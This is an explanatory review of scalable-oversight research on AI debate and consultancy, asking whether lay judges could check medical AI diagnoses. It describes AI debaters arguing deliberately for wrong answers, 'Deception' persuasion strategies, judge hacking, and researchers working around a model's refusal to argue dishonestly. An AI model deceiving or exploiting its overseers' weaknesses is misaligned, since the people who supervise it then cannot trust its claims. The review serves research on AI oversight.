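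Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time, and a debate judge reaches the right verdict 88% of the time, whether the AI's answer is right or wrong. She would be right slightly more often if she accepted every answer, but then 10% of the answers she accepted would be wrong, instead of 1.5%. Out of 1,000 answers, she catches 88 of the 100 errors and rejects 108 right answers. The nurses and physicians in the earlier example would catch 50 errors and reject 150 right answers. This comparison favours the debate judges, though, because they had practised for weeks and knew that exactly one of the two answers was right.

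### Verified quotes

In Khan and colleagues' study, debaters had to mark their quotations, and a simple program checked each one for an exact match in the story, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. The program labelled each quotation verified or unverified, and judges had instructions to trust only the verified ones. In a survey during the study, 81% of the human judges who replied said they relied mostly on quotations.

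Model judges became less accurate when Khan and colleagues removed the quotations, because debaters with the wrong answer could lie more easily. With quotations alone, the judges were more accurate than with both quotations and arguments. The 2022 experiments also found that quotations helped and arguments didn't. Some of debate's advantage therefore comes from having someone on each side select evidence. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments because they are more natural to read and closer to how people use language models.

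A verified quotation proves only that the words are in the text. A debater can still quote a misleading line or leave out the line after it, and the judge depends on the opposing debater to supply what is missing.

### What happens when debaters become more persuasive

If debate is to supervise stronger systems, judges should not do worse as the debaters improve. Khan and colleagues tested this by making models more persuasive. In their most effective method, a model wrote many drafts of each argument, sometimes 16 or more, and another model, which had not read the story, picked the one most likely to convince the judge. They then ran a tournament among 20 versions of the debaters and rated each by its wins and losses, as in chess.

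GPT-4-Turbo, acting as judge, chose the right answer more often as the debaters became more persuasive. The debaters got better at defending both right and wrong answers, but they improved more when defending the right one. In consultancy, the judge's accuracy fell as the consultant became more persuasive. Khan and colleagues suggest that models trained on human feedback already argue well for right answers, so selecting further for persuasiveness helps wrong answers most. With no opponent to expose the arguments for wrong answers, the judge accepts more of them.

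Results with human judges also suggest that more skilled arguers make judges more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy. When Khan and colleagues replaced GPT-4-Turbo with less persuasive models, human judges of debates became less accurate. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges were more accurate in debate with skilled human debaters than with GPT-4 (84% versus 78%), but less accurate in consultancy (74% versus 80%). Neither difference is statistically significant on its own.

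*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) later found the same link with a different method. The researchers kept the model fixed and evolved the instructions that told it how to argue, discarding the less persuasive half in each generation. In one test, the persuasiveness of a set of instructions correlated with the judge's accuracy at 0.89. But that test used only ten questions, and the study deliberately kept one group of bad strategies, which would strengthen the correlation if the calculation included them.

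In the same study, however, instructions based on rational argument led for most of a run with 100 questions, until those in the "Deception" category overtook them in the last two generations. Some very persuasive strategies may mislead the judge even when the correlation across all strategies is positive. None of these experiments trained the debaters for long against a judge's weaknesses, so they provide little evidence about judge hacking, in which an AI exploits those weaknesses to win approval for wrong answers.

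### From a story to a patient record

A patient record is like one of these stories when a line in it settles the question. If two AIs disagree about whether a patient already takes a blood thinner, one can quote the medication list, and a lay judge can read it. A single quotation would also give the neurologist who received only "CT head normal" the information she lacks.

The resemblance breaks down when the line needs interpreting. In the Boston emergency case, a debater could have quoted the patient's history of lupus, but a lay judge would also have to know that lupus can inflame the heart. Even in the story experiments, which required no special knowledge, Khan and colleagues cited the difficulty of supporting the answer with quotations in 26% of the wrong debate verdicts. In 14%, the right answer required a large inference or a guess beyond the text. Such inferences are common in diagnosis,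 because the record lists findings and the doctor has to decide how strongly each one counts.

A debater can sometimes fill the gap by quoting a guideline. This gives the judge a rule from outside the debate, but she still has to decide whether it fits the patient. Citations can also make wrong answers more convincing. In a study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians accepted a model's wrong answers more often when they came with a citation that seemed to support them. In a debate, the opponent could challenge a misleading citation, but only by making another medical claim.

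Quotations from records also prove less than quotations from stories, because a record can be wrong or incomplete, while whatever a story states about its plot is true. A verified quotation of "severe headache" shows that someone typed those words, but not whether the pain came on within a minute. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified evidence, a dishonest debater could invent a version of events in which its answer was right. A debater could do something similar when the record is incomplete, since neither side can quote the answer to a question that nobody asked. If the judge is the patient, she can supply the missing fact herself, unlike the judge of a hidden story.

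The experiments also posed questions in an easier form than diagnosis does. Each question had exactly two answers, one of them right, and the researchers had filtered out questions on which careful readers disagreed. A differential diagnosis may contain six conditions. If the right one is fourth on the list and the two debaters argue for the top two, the judge cannot reach a correct verdict, however well they argue.

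When a judge lacks only the evidence, not the expertise to interpret it, letting her read it may be a simpler solution than debate. Kenton and colleagues gave some model judges the whole article behind the questions. Judges that saw a debate did better than those that answered without the article, but no better than those that read it. A specialist with a two-page record should therefore probably just read it. Debate has more to offer when the record runs to hundreds of pages and she has ten minutes. However, the stories in Khan and colleagues' experiment had a median length of only about 7,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and the paper leaves open whether the results would hold for much larger amounts of evidence.

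The patient's brother would gain less from reading the record, because he already had it and didn't know what the two times meant. The judges in the story experiments, however, understood every line the debaters showed them.

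## When the judge lacks the knowledge: debate and consultancy experiments

To test whether debate helps a judge who lacks knowledge, like the patient's brother, researchers have to show the judge everything the debaters can see and choose questions the judge still can't answer reliably. They have mostly used weaker language models as judges, because models are cheap and can judge thousands of debates. Two larger studies used lay people, and one of them tested claims about COVID-19.

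### Debate compared with no help at all

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the broadest comparison. Some of their tasks were reading questions about an article hidden from the judge. They also used five sets of text questions with nothing hidden from the judge, on subjects including mathematics, logic, common misconceptions and very difficult science, and one set of questions with images. Every question had two possible answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro made the arguments, and four models of different strengths judged them.

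Debate beat consultancy on every task. But on the five text datasets where nothing was hidden from the judge, debate often did no better than direct judgement, in which the judge hears no AI argument.

| Judge | Debate compared with direct judgement |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (the weakest) | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (the same model as the debaters) | Worse |

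Kenton and colleagues think Gemma was too weak to learn much from the arguments, while Gemini 1.5 Pro had nothing to learn from debaters with no more knowledge than it had. The two judges in between are the best guide to real oversight, and they gained little or nothing. This may be partly because developers mostly tune models to answer questions directly, not to judge debates. If so, people might do better than these results suggest.

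Results were just as mixed with newer models. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten developments in science and technology, such as nuclear fusion and lab-grown embryo models. Claude Opus 4.5 argued for both statements in each pair. GPT-5.2 picked the true statement 84.9% of the time before reading the debates and 90.4% afterwards. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this could be due to chance (p = 0.068). Three small open models also became less accurate, but the fall was statistically significant only for Gemma 3 4B, which went from 72.3% to 47.5%. Unlike in the DeepMind study, debate did not clearly beat consultancy when Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge.

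Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The judge models had probably been trained on the relevant facts, so most of them had little to gain. The results also fit the idea that debate works best in a middle range, where the judge knows less than the debaters but can still follow them. The researchers call this tentative because they didn't vary the knowledge gap directly. It isn't obvious where a lay person would fall in that range on a medical question. The brother knows far less medicine than the debaters, but he can follow an argument in ordinary English.

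### When the AI chooses its own answer

A real diagnostic system argues for the answer it selected. Kenton and colleagues approximated this by analysing only the consultancies in which the consultant's assigned answer matched the one Gemini 1.5 Pro would have chosen. On the text questions where no information was hidden from the judge, Gemini's choice was right 84% of the time.

The consultant convinced judges as easily when it had chosen the wrong answer as when it had chosen the right one, so the judges' discrimination index was about zero. A developer who trained a model on their approval would reward its mistakes along with its correct answers.

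Kenton and colleagues did the same for debate, where a second debater argued against the first one's choice. Judges then caught far more of the wrong answers but also rejected more of the right ones. On the same questions, the weaker judges were less accurate overall with debate than with consultancy. But for a patient whose scan has been misread, how often judges catch wrong answers matters more than their overall accuracy.

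### An AI that lies too badly to test the judge

Researchers at New York University ran one of the most direct human tests of a knowledge gap. They asked five people with no programming experience which of two outputs a piece of code would produce. Either two language models debated the answer or one argued alone as a consultant, and the judges could also search the web. All five already knew the format from judging debates about stories they couldn't read. The team ran two pilots, each with ten debates and ten consultancies, then stopped pursuing the project in that form.

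The problem was the models' arguments, not the judges. On the easier questions, GPT-4 Turbo couldn't argue competently for wrong answers. On harder questions, Claude 3 Opus made too many mistakes on both sides. It also refused to help if its instructions hinted at lying, so the researchers removed those hints. They even gave the model arguing for the wrong answer a doctored record of the code running, but it still made obvious errors.

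The team didn't see this as evidence against debate. Judges did so well in consultancy that the models clearly weren't exploiting the judges' ignorance, so the pilots couldn't show whether debate protects against such exploitation. A medical study would face the same problem, so before testing debate it would have to show that a dishonest consultant can fool its lay judges.

The judges also made little use of the search box, visiting fewer than one website on average. One reader of the results suggested asking both AIs what to search for. The brother could ask each debater which guideline covers a normal scan after a sudden headache. If both named the same one, he would have a source that neither AI had written, though he would still have to understand it.

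### A critic who knows more and a judge who checks

Elasky and colleagues did not require any model to lie. One model, the proposer, solved a problem and defended its solution. A second, the critic, was free to agree or disagree, and a weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. In the consultancy version, the judge heard only from the proposer. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require working out a rule from a few examples. A computer can check the answers to both kinds of problem.

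The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, an average of how well they identified right solutions and how well they identified wrong ones, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. The researchers also read samples of the judges' correct verdicts to see whether the judge had checked the solution or only summarised what the others said.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change in score with debate (points) | Verdicts with checking, consultancy → debate |
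|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

For the first three pairs, debate reduced the share of wrong solutions that judges approved by 7.3 to 10.0 points, while the share of right solutions they rejected stayed roughly the same. With simpler instructions, the gain for the large Qwen models shrank to 7.3 points but remained significant.

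In the three pairs that benefited, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objection as something to check. In the two pairs that didn't benefit, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once the critic had spoken. The experiment had only five pairs, and none met just one of these two conditions, so it can't show what would happen if only one failed.

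That is the case that matters for lay judges. A capable medical AI is almost certainly better than the brother at spotting a wrong diagnosis, so the first condition should hold. The second is doubtful. A judge can check an objection to a program by working through an example input, and can test a rule for a puzzle against the examples. The brother can check the hour of the scan but not why it matters medically, so on that point he can only take the critic's word. Elasky and colleagues describe the benefit in less checkable fields as a hypothesis.

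If a critic does help, one short objection may be enough. Judges who saw only the opening statements did as well as those who also saw the rebuttals, and among the pairs that benefited, the two versions led to the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three. An independent critique would require far fewer resources than a full debate. In the headache case, it could be a single sentence giving the hour of the scan and the guideline's six-hour limit.

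Hearing more arguments for the same answer doesn't have this effect. When Elasky and colleagues added a second consultant on the programming tasks, the judges did not significantly improve.

### Letting the experts change their minds

In an ordinary debate, neither side can concede, even if the other has just proved it wrong. The judge has to settle the dispute however technical it becomes. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, borrowed a different approach from human mediation:

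1. Two models answer a question and explain their reasoning. If they disagree, the process begins.
2. Each reads the other's argument and identifies the crux, which is the particular premise or step they disagree about.
3. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and writes a new argument.
4. They stop when they agree or run out of rounds, and a weaker judge reads the exchange and decides.

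The questions came from three sets of expert-level exams. Jiang and colleagues considered only disputes in which at least one model started with the right answer. The judges, which were also language models, were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with standard debate, about the same as guessing at random between the two answers.

The paper's theory explains why a weak judge might benefit. Let r be the share of disputes in which the models end up agreeing on the right answer, and w the share in which they agree on the wrong one. The rest, 1 − r − w, stay unresolved, and the judge decides those correctly with probability q. If she accepts every agreement, her accuracy is

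r + (1 − r − w)q.

In a standard debate every dispute stays unresolved, so her accuracy is simply q. Collaboration therefore does better when r(1 − q) > wq, or

r/w > q/(1 − q).

If a judge can only guess, q is 0.5, and agreements on the right answer only have to outnumber agreements on a wrong one. In the study by Khan and colleagues, human judges of debates about hidden stories were right 88% of the time. If q is 0.88, right agreements would have to be more than seven times as common as wrong ones. This calculation assumes that q is the same under both methods, but disputes that survive several rounds of discussion are probably harder to judge.

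The same formula shows that the method has a weakness, because a judge who accepts every agreement catches none of the errors that the two models agree on. Most of the improvement comes from the models correcting each other, and the judge largely defers to the pair. That may be fine if both models are honest, as Jiang and colleagues assume, but it provides little protection if they aren't.

In the headache case, the method would work well if one system had learned that a normal scan rules out a bleed and the other had learned about the six-hour limit. The crux would then be the time of the scan, which the brother can look up. If both had learned the same wrong rule, their answers would match from the start and he would have no dispute to judge.

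### Lay judges and health claims

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports the human experiment closest to medicine. It used 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific papers, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones. The researchers screened 650 people and chose 68 as judges, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half sceptical of those views. The judges first answered whether a claim was true or false, then questioned either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant over three rounds. The study compared 448 sessions of each kind.

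| Judges' views on COVID-19 | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Judges were about ten points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. The advantage was 15.2 points for judges with mainstream views and 4.7 points for sceptics, but the sceptics' difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.2).

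Debate improved accuracy by about seven points both among mainstream judges, who already accepted the science, and among sceptics. Its advantage over consultancy was larger among mainstream judges because consultancy made them less accurate and sceptics more accurate. However, a formal test of whether debate's advantage depended on judges' views was inconclusive (p = 0.13).

The consultancy results show that a single confident AI can often talk a lay person out of a right answer. In 140 sessions, the judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, and the judge kept the right answer in 69. Judges with mainstream views kept it in 30 of 76. They may have been used to agreeing with experts who back their claims with references, though the study doesn't test this. Consultants who argued for the truth were more persuasive, changing the minds of 62 of the 83 judges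 who had started out wrong.

Across all sessions, judges accepted 84% of the consultants' right answers and caught 37% of the wrong ones, which gives a discrimination index of 0.21. The 70.1% accuracy in debate corresponds to an index of about 0.40.

Debate also made judges' confidence more realistic, but not enough to make it reliable. The average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Answering "50%" every time would score 0.25, so judges did slightly better than that after debate and worse after consultancy.

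These judges had lived through the pandemic and were right on more than 60% of the claims before hearing from any AI. A patient usually knows much less about her own possible diagnoses. The debaters also received reference sources that the judges had not read, so part of the knowledge gap came from unequal access to evidence rather than a lack of training.

### People who start out wrong

Carro and colleagues chose subjects that most people know little about. Besides testing models, they recruited people online and kept responses from 507 of them. Each participant first chose between two general statements about a topic, such as whether anyone has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft, and then between two specific statements, one true and one false. Participants then read a debate of three short rounds or questioned a consultant, and chose again. They were told not to look anything up.

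Among the 92 people in the main debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain (p = 0.028). Nineteen switched from a wrong answer to the right one, and four switched the other way. Among the 80 who talked to a consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Sixteen switched to the right answer and 18 switched away from it, yet the group's average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

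The debate group's accuracy started unusually low, so its gain of 16 points may overstate the effect. Two other groups also read debates before a discussion. One improved from 52.0% to 63.0% and the other from 50.5% to 54.3%, though neither gain was significant on its own. Across all 324 people in the three groups, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, and this gain of about ten points is probably a better estimate.

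One debate, about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, shows why the judges found the task hard. The honest debater pointed out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976. The dishonest one replied that the government's research had shown such aircraft weren't viable, and that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist. A judge who has heard of Concorde can settle this at once, but one who hasn't can only weigh one assertion against the other, because the debaters had no verified quotations to offer.

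Prior beliefs mattered at least as much as the debate. People who started with the true general belief went from 61.7% to 70.2% correct on the specific statements. Those who started with the false one improved much more, from 20.0% to 44.4%, but most of them were still wrong.

The overall figure of 57.6% therefore depends on how many judges of each kind the study included. The researchers balanced the two groups by design, removing some responses at random where one group was too large. At the same rates, final accuracy would be about 68% if 90% of the judges had held the true general belief, and 47% if only 10% had. An attractive but wrong diagnosis could easily produce the second situation. For example, a family that has watched a woman suffer migraines for years will tend to think that this headache is another one.

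### How far this is from clinical reliability

A result of 57.6% on a choice between two answers is only 7.6 points better than chance. With 92 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 68%, so the result is consistent with chance.

Suppose judges with this accuracy reviewed 1,000 diagnoses from an AI that is right 90% of the time, and were equally accurate on its right and wrong answers. They would catch 58 of the 100 errors but also reject 382 of the 900 right answers, sending those patients for a second opinion. Of the answers they accepted, 7.6% would be wrong, compared with 10% without review. Judges as accurate as those in the COVID-19 study would catch 70 errors and reject 269 right answers, which would still let through 30 wrong diagnoses.

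Some of the low accuracy may be due to the questions. The researchers wrote the statements themselves and didn't have experts check them. One of the general statements they counted as true is that 3D printing has "enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs". A well-informed reader could object that nobody has printed a complete working organ for a patient.

Another 89 participants read a debate and then answered a question on a different part of the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, almost the same as those who answered the debated question. This was not significantly better than chance either, so it is weak evidence that what people learn from a debate carries over to related questions.

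### Juries, votes and confidence

Several lay judges together might be more reliable than one. Carro and colleagues tested this by sorting people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and combining their answers afterwards. A simple majority vote was right for 62.5% of the groups, up from 43.1% before the debate. Giving more weight to confident judges raised the figure to 65.3%, the highest in the human experiments, though this was a difference of only two groups.

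This is about as much as we would expect voting to add. If each judge is right with probability p and the judges err independently, a majority of three is right with probability p²(3 − 2p). People who had read a debate were right 58.6% of the time on average, so a majority of three would be right 62.8% of the time. On the same assumptions, reaching 90% would take about 55 judges.

People don't err independently, though, when they share a mistaken belief. In the groups where most members started with the false general belief, the weighted vote was right only 44.4% of the time. Adding more people like them would tend to make the result worse. Before a jury of lay people could be trusted with a diagnosis, someone would have to know that most of them didn't share the same misconception at the start.

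Discussing the debate with others didn't help participants. When two to four of them discussed it in a chat room for three to ten minutes, their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their confidence rose from 66 to 71. Among participants who discussed it with two language models, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be due to chance.

Discussion sometimes made model judges less accurate. The researchers instructed copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to start from a true or a false belief and put them in panels of three. When they required a panel to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. In panels without that requirement, the only judge with the true belief gave up a right answer more often than the only judge with the false belief corrected a wrong one (25.8% against 17.7%). Panels of seven that mixed different models improved from 58.3% to 64.3%, but they also played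 characters with different backgrounds, so the improvement may not be due to the models themselves.

Filtering judgements by confidence improved accuracy more than discussion did. Among people who had read a debate, accuracy was 74.0% for those who were at least 75% confident afterwards, compared with 61.3% for everyone in that analysis. Raising the threshold to 85% gave 75.0% accuracy and kept only 27.6% of the judgements. In the hidden-story debates, a 75% threshold gave 94% accuracy and kept 65% of the questions. A rule that refers every doubtful case to a doctor would therefore refer far more cases when the judge lacks the knowledge, and a quarter of the confident verdicts could still be wrong.

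### No test yet on real diagnoses

None of these experiments asked lay people to judge AI debates about a patient's diagnosis, and no published study that did so had been found by early October 2026. The COVID-19 study comes closest, but it concerned general claims with settled answers. A diagnosis requires applying true general claims to one person, whose age, history and symptoms may change how much each claim matters.

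Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their questions were hard because the content was unfamiliar, and that none required a long chain of reasoning. The argument about the 14-hour scan combines unfamiliar content with five steps of reasoning, and the brother would have to find the one false step. In the human experiments, people only had to say which of two statements was true.

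## Weaker models as judges of medical reasoning

Language models already grade thousands of diagnoses. What we can learn about non-experts from a model judge depends on how much of the doctors' knowledge it receives with the task.

### Where the medical knowledge comes from

Researchers use models as graders in four main ways. The table applies each one to the argument about the 14-hour scan.

| Method | What the judge does | Where the medical knowledge comes from |
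|---|---|---|
| Overall score | Reads the record and the argument and gives a mark | The judge's own training |
| Rubric | Checks the argument against criteria such as "states that a normal scan after six hours is not conclusive" | The doctors who wrote the criteria |
| Reference answer | Compares the argument with a doctor's diagnosis and reasoning | The doctors who worked through the case |
| Panel of models | Several judges use one of these methods, and researchers combine their marks | Whichever source that method uses |

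Only the overall score tests whether the judge can recognise the faulty step without help. With the rubric, the judge applies expertise that doctors have already written down. It only has to notice that the argument lacks a particular statement, which a layperson could do almost as well. A sandwiching experiment keeps experts out until the final grading, so it could use neither the rubric nor the reference answer.

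HealthBench is a collection of health conversations with rubrics written for each case. Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?*, note that such detailed criteria can make automated grading more reliable but take a lot of work to write. An answer could also meet every criterion and still contain a mistake that the rubric's writers did not foresee.

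Disagreement among doctors limits how closely a model's grades can match theirs. If two doctors grade each answer and disagree in 22.5% of cases, as HealthBench's physicians did, a model can match only one of them in those cases. Its average agreement with a single doctor therefore can't exceed about 89%.

Model judges can also fall well short of doctors. Rouillard and colleagues cite an evaluation of clinical support in Rwanda in which even the best model judges matched experts on only four of 11 criteria. Some models were consistently too harsh and others too lenient. The judges did worse on Kinyarwanda text and missed demographic biases that local doctors noticed.

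### A jury of three models

Rouillard and colleagues' own results were much more favourable. Panels of two specialists diagnosed 300 real cases from South African public hospitals, then graded 300 diagnoses by AI systems and 30 by the doctors on the wards. They scored each from 1 to 5 on the diagnosis, the differential diagnosis and patient safety, and scored the AI systems on clinical reasoning as well.

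Claude Opus 4.1 from Anthropic, Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google and o3 from OpenAI graded the same diagnoses. The researchers averaged the three marks to get the jury's score. A second set of doctors regraded 30 of the AI diagnoses. Both the jury and these doctors worked from the first panel's diagnosis and reasoning, without the full case.

The table shows how closely each of them agreed with the first panel about which diagnoses were better. A rank correlation of 1 means two graders ranked the diagnoses in the same order, and 0 means their orders are unrelated.

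| Mark | Jury and first panel | Second and first panels |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Differential diagnosis | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Clinical reasoning | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| Patient safety | 0.52 | 0.29 |

The doctors' figures are uncertain because they come from only 30 diagnoses. For the diagnosis mark, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.07 to 0.67. Rouillard and colleagues repeatedly resampled these 30 diagnoses and compared both groups on each sample. The jury did better than the doctors in 76% of samples for the diagnosis mark and in 99.7% for clinical reasoning. The jury's advantage is therefore well supported for reasoning but could be due to chance for diagnosis.

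The jury's marks averaged about 0.9 to 1.3 points lower than the doctors'. The researchers corrected for this by fitting a curve that predicts the first panel's marks from the jury's. This removed the average difference but hardly changed the ranking. The correction required 330 diagnoses that experts had already graded, so doctors supplied the calibration data as well as the reference answers.

A judge that grades harshly on average can still overlook a dangerous mistake. Rouillard and colleagues counted a severe error when the first panel gave a diagnosis a safety mark of 1 or 2 and another grader's mark was at least three points higher. The jury made this error on 4.2% of the dangerous diagnoses, compared with 16.7% for the second set of doctors, but those doctors made at most two such errors, so their rate is a very rough estimate.

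These results suggest that a model given a specialist's answer can compare another answer with it about as consistently as a doctor can. This is useful for testing many AI systems on cases that doctors have already solved. They don't show that the jury could have graded the diagnoses without the specialist's answer, or that a weak model can supervise a strong one. The jury's three models had produced 142 of the 300 AI diagnoses.

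The models showed no sign of favouring diagnoses from their own company's systems, with a difference of at most 0.041 points on the five-point scale. This is reassuring, but the judges had a reference answer, which would have exposed many of the mistakes they shared with related systems. Without one, a judge might be more lenient towards those mistakes.

In another test, the jury measured how much the AI systems' diagnoses differed from the ward doctors'. When the difference was large, the specialist panel was also more likely to disagree with the ward doctors. A hospital could use this measure to decide which cases a specialist should review, without having a specialist solve them all first. The medical knowledge comes from the systems that make the diagnoses, and the method would miss any error that both they and the ward doctors made.

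### Debates before a judge that cannot see the note

Two research groups have tested debate with a model judge that could not read the patient's notes. In both groups' tests, the task was to decide whether a short clinical note contained an error. The notes came from a collection based on medical exam questions. To create the errors, researchers had replaced a correct diagnosis, treatment or other medical term with a wrong one. Two physicians who tried the task on half of the collection's test notes were right 81.25% and 68.90% of the time.

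Maiga, Shah and Yilmaz (2025), in *Error Detection in Medical Note through Multi Agent Debate*, gave a medical note to two AI agents. One could search the Mayo Clinic's website, which the researchers chose for its professional perspective, and the other could search WebMD, which is written for patients. Each agent made an argument and then answered the other's. The judge saw only these arguments and had no outside sources. Both agents and the judge were copies of GPT-4o.

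The researchers tested the system on 500 notes, about half of which contained an error, and compared it with other ways of using GPT-4o.

| System | Accuracy | p-value for the difference from debate |
|---|---|---|
| One model, without sources or examples | 66.0% | below 0.001 |
| One model with WebMD | 70.2% | 0.002 |
| MDAgents, a medical discussion system | 70.6% | 0.004 |
| One model with the Mayo Clinic's website | 72.6% | 0.029 |
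| AutoGen, a discussion among four roles | 74.6% | 0.157 |
| Debate before the judge | 78.8% | |

Debate beat every other method except AutoGen by a statistically significant margin. But the debaters had two websites between them and each single model had only one, so some of the gain may come from the second source rather than the argument. A single model with both websites would have been a better comparison. The experiment also had no consultancy condition, so it doesn't show how much the opponent contributed.

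The judge was the same model as the debaters, so it had an information gap but no gap in medical knowledge. It was in the position of the neurologist who receives only "CT head normal", not that of the patient's brother. Even so, Maiga and colleagues found that judges consistently preferred longer arguments, whatever their substance, so they limited each contribution to 300 words.

*BLUEmed* (You, Tran and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design with the same two websites. If the agents disagreed about the note, each wrote a reply to the other. The judge still could not see the note, but this time it could check the agents' claims against passages from both websites. The system then applied fixed rules to the judge's decision, mostly to remove false alarms. For example, it treated the note as correct if neither agent had named both a wrong term and its correction.

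The test used 597 notes, and GPT-4o again played every role. The table shows the results when the models' instructions included a few solved examples. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

| System | Accuracy | Errors caught | Correct notes accepted | Discrimination index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model with the Mayo Clinic's website | 57.3% | 28.0% | 89% | 0.17 |
| One model with WebMD | 59.0% | 29.9% | 91% | 0.20 |
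| Debate without websites | 55.9% | 80.2% | 30% | 0.10 |
| BLUEmed | 69.1% | 63.9% | 75% | 0.39 |

Debate without websites had the highest catch rate of the four, but only because it called most notes wrong, and its discrimination index was the lowest. Adding websites made the system far better at telling good notes from bad, which supports the view that debate needs evidence the judge can rely on. The rules against false alarms may also have contributed, but You and colleagues did not measure their effect separately.

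BLUEmed's 69.1% is lower than the 78.8% in the earlier study, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the samples and instructions differed. The single models with websites also scored much lower in the later test. You et al. do not consider their system accurate enough to work alone and suggest using it to flag notes for a clinician.

The study also tested other models in place of GPT-4o. Without solved examples, Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta, caught only 7.4% of the errors. But it played both the debating agents and the judge, so the result doesn't show how a weak judge would do with strong debaters. With examples, the newer GPT-5.2 scored 61.5%, below GPT-4o.

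### Discussion is not oversight

Researchers also use the term "multi-agent debate" for systems in which several models discuss a question to answer it better. Examples include MDAgents, AutoGen and Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO. The discussion may improve the answer, but the person who receives it still has to decide whether to believe it. If the models agree on a wrong diagnosis, the system will present it with the added authority of a consensus.

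An oversight experiment instead tests whether a judge can catch a system's mistakes, even when the system argues for a wrong answer. The two medical debates fall in between, because they had a separate judge that could not see the note, but every agent was trying to find the truth. Their accuracy is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if one agent were defending a diagnosis it had reason to know was wrong.

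### What sways a model judge

A model judge that sees only arguments must be able to resist persuasive false claims. Omar and colleagues tested 20 models on this in a study published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in early 2026, asking them to identify incorrect or invented medical information. The models accepted about 9% of false claims in casual language and 46% in formal clinical language, according to Live Science's *'Rectal garlic insertion for immune support'*. One hospital discharge note included false advice to drink cold milk to soothe symptoms of bleeding from an inflamed gullet, and several models treated it as ordinary guidance, according to *Can Medical AI Lie?* from Mount Sinai, which led the study.

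The comparison doesn't quite establish the conclusion, drawn by one of the study's senior authors, that the way a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is correct. Live Science reported that the study presented the same claims in two styles, but the summary on HealthManagement.org, *Accessing LLM vulnerability to medical misinformation*, describes separate sets of claims, which would differ in content as well as style. The casual claims were 140 health rumours from social media, and the clinical ones were recommendations that physicians had invented and inserted into real discharge notes.

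So the content differed as well as the style. Training data probably contains many corrections of a common rumour, but it can't contain a correction of advice that a physician has just made up. A single false sentence is also easier to miss in a long, otherwise accurate note. A third collection, of short clinical scenarios that physicians had checked, had a low acceptance rate, which suggests that a medical setting alone doesn't explain the 46%.

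Model size also mattered. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) accepted more than 45% of false claims on average, while those with more than 30 billion usually accepted less than 25%. There were exceptions, and a mid-sized model accepted the fewest. The overall pattern is a problem for scalable oversight because the judge is usually the smaller model.

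Accounts of the study conflict on whether an appeal to authority makes models more likely to accept a false claim. Live Science reported that an endorsement from a senior clinician made models more sceptical, but the HealthManagement.org summary lists appeals to authority among the few framings that increased acceptance. *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) supports the summary, reporting that every model was vulnerable to false information from users and that an assertive tone had the greatest effect.

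Someone else's opinion can also change a model's diagnosis. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) gave models 61 published hospital cases, with and without a clinician's differential diagnosis and suggested next steps. They tested eight models in 21 configurations, which differed mainly in how much reasoning the model did before answering. They instructed each model to do its own analysis.

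When the clinician was an expert, the models listed the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average, and all 21 configurations improved. But the expert's list always contained the correct diagnosis, so a model could improve just by copying that list. When the clinician's list left out the correct diagnosis, the models included it 5.4 points less often on average. This drop was statistically significant in 14 configurations. It was largest for GPT-4o, at 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro was barely affected.

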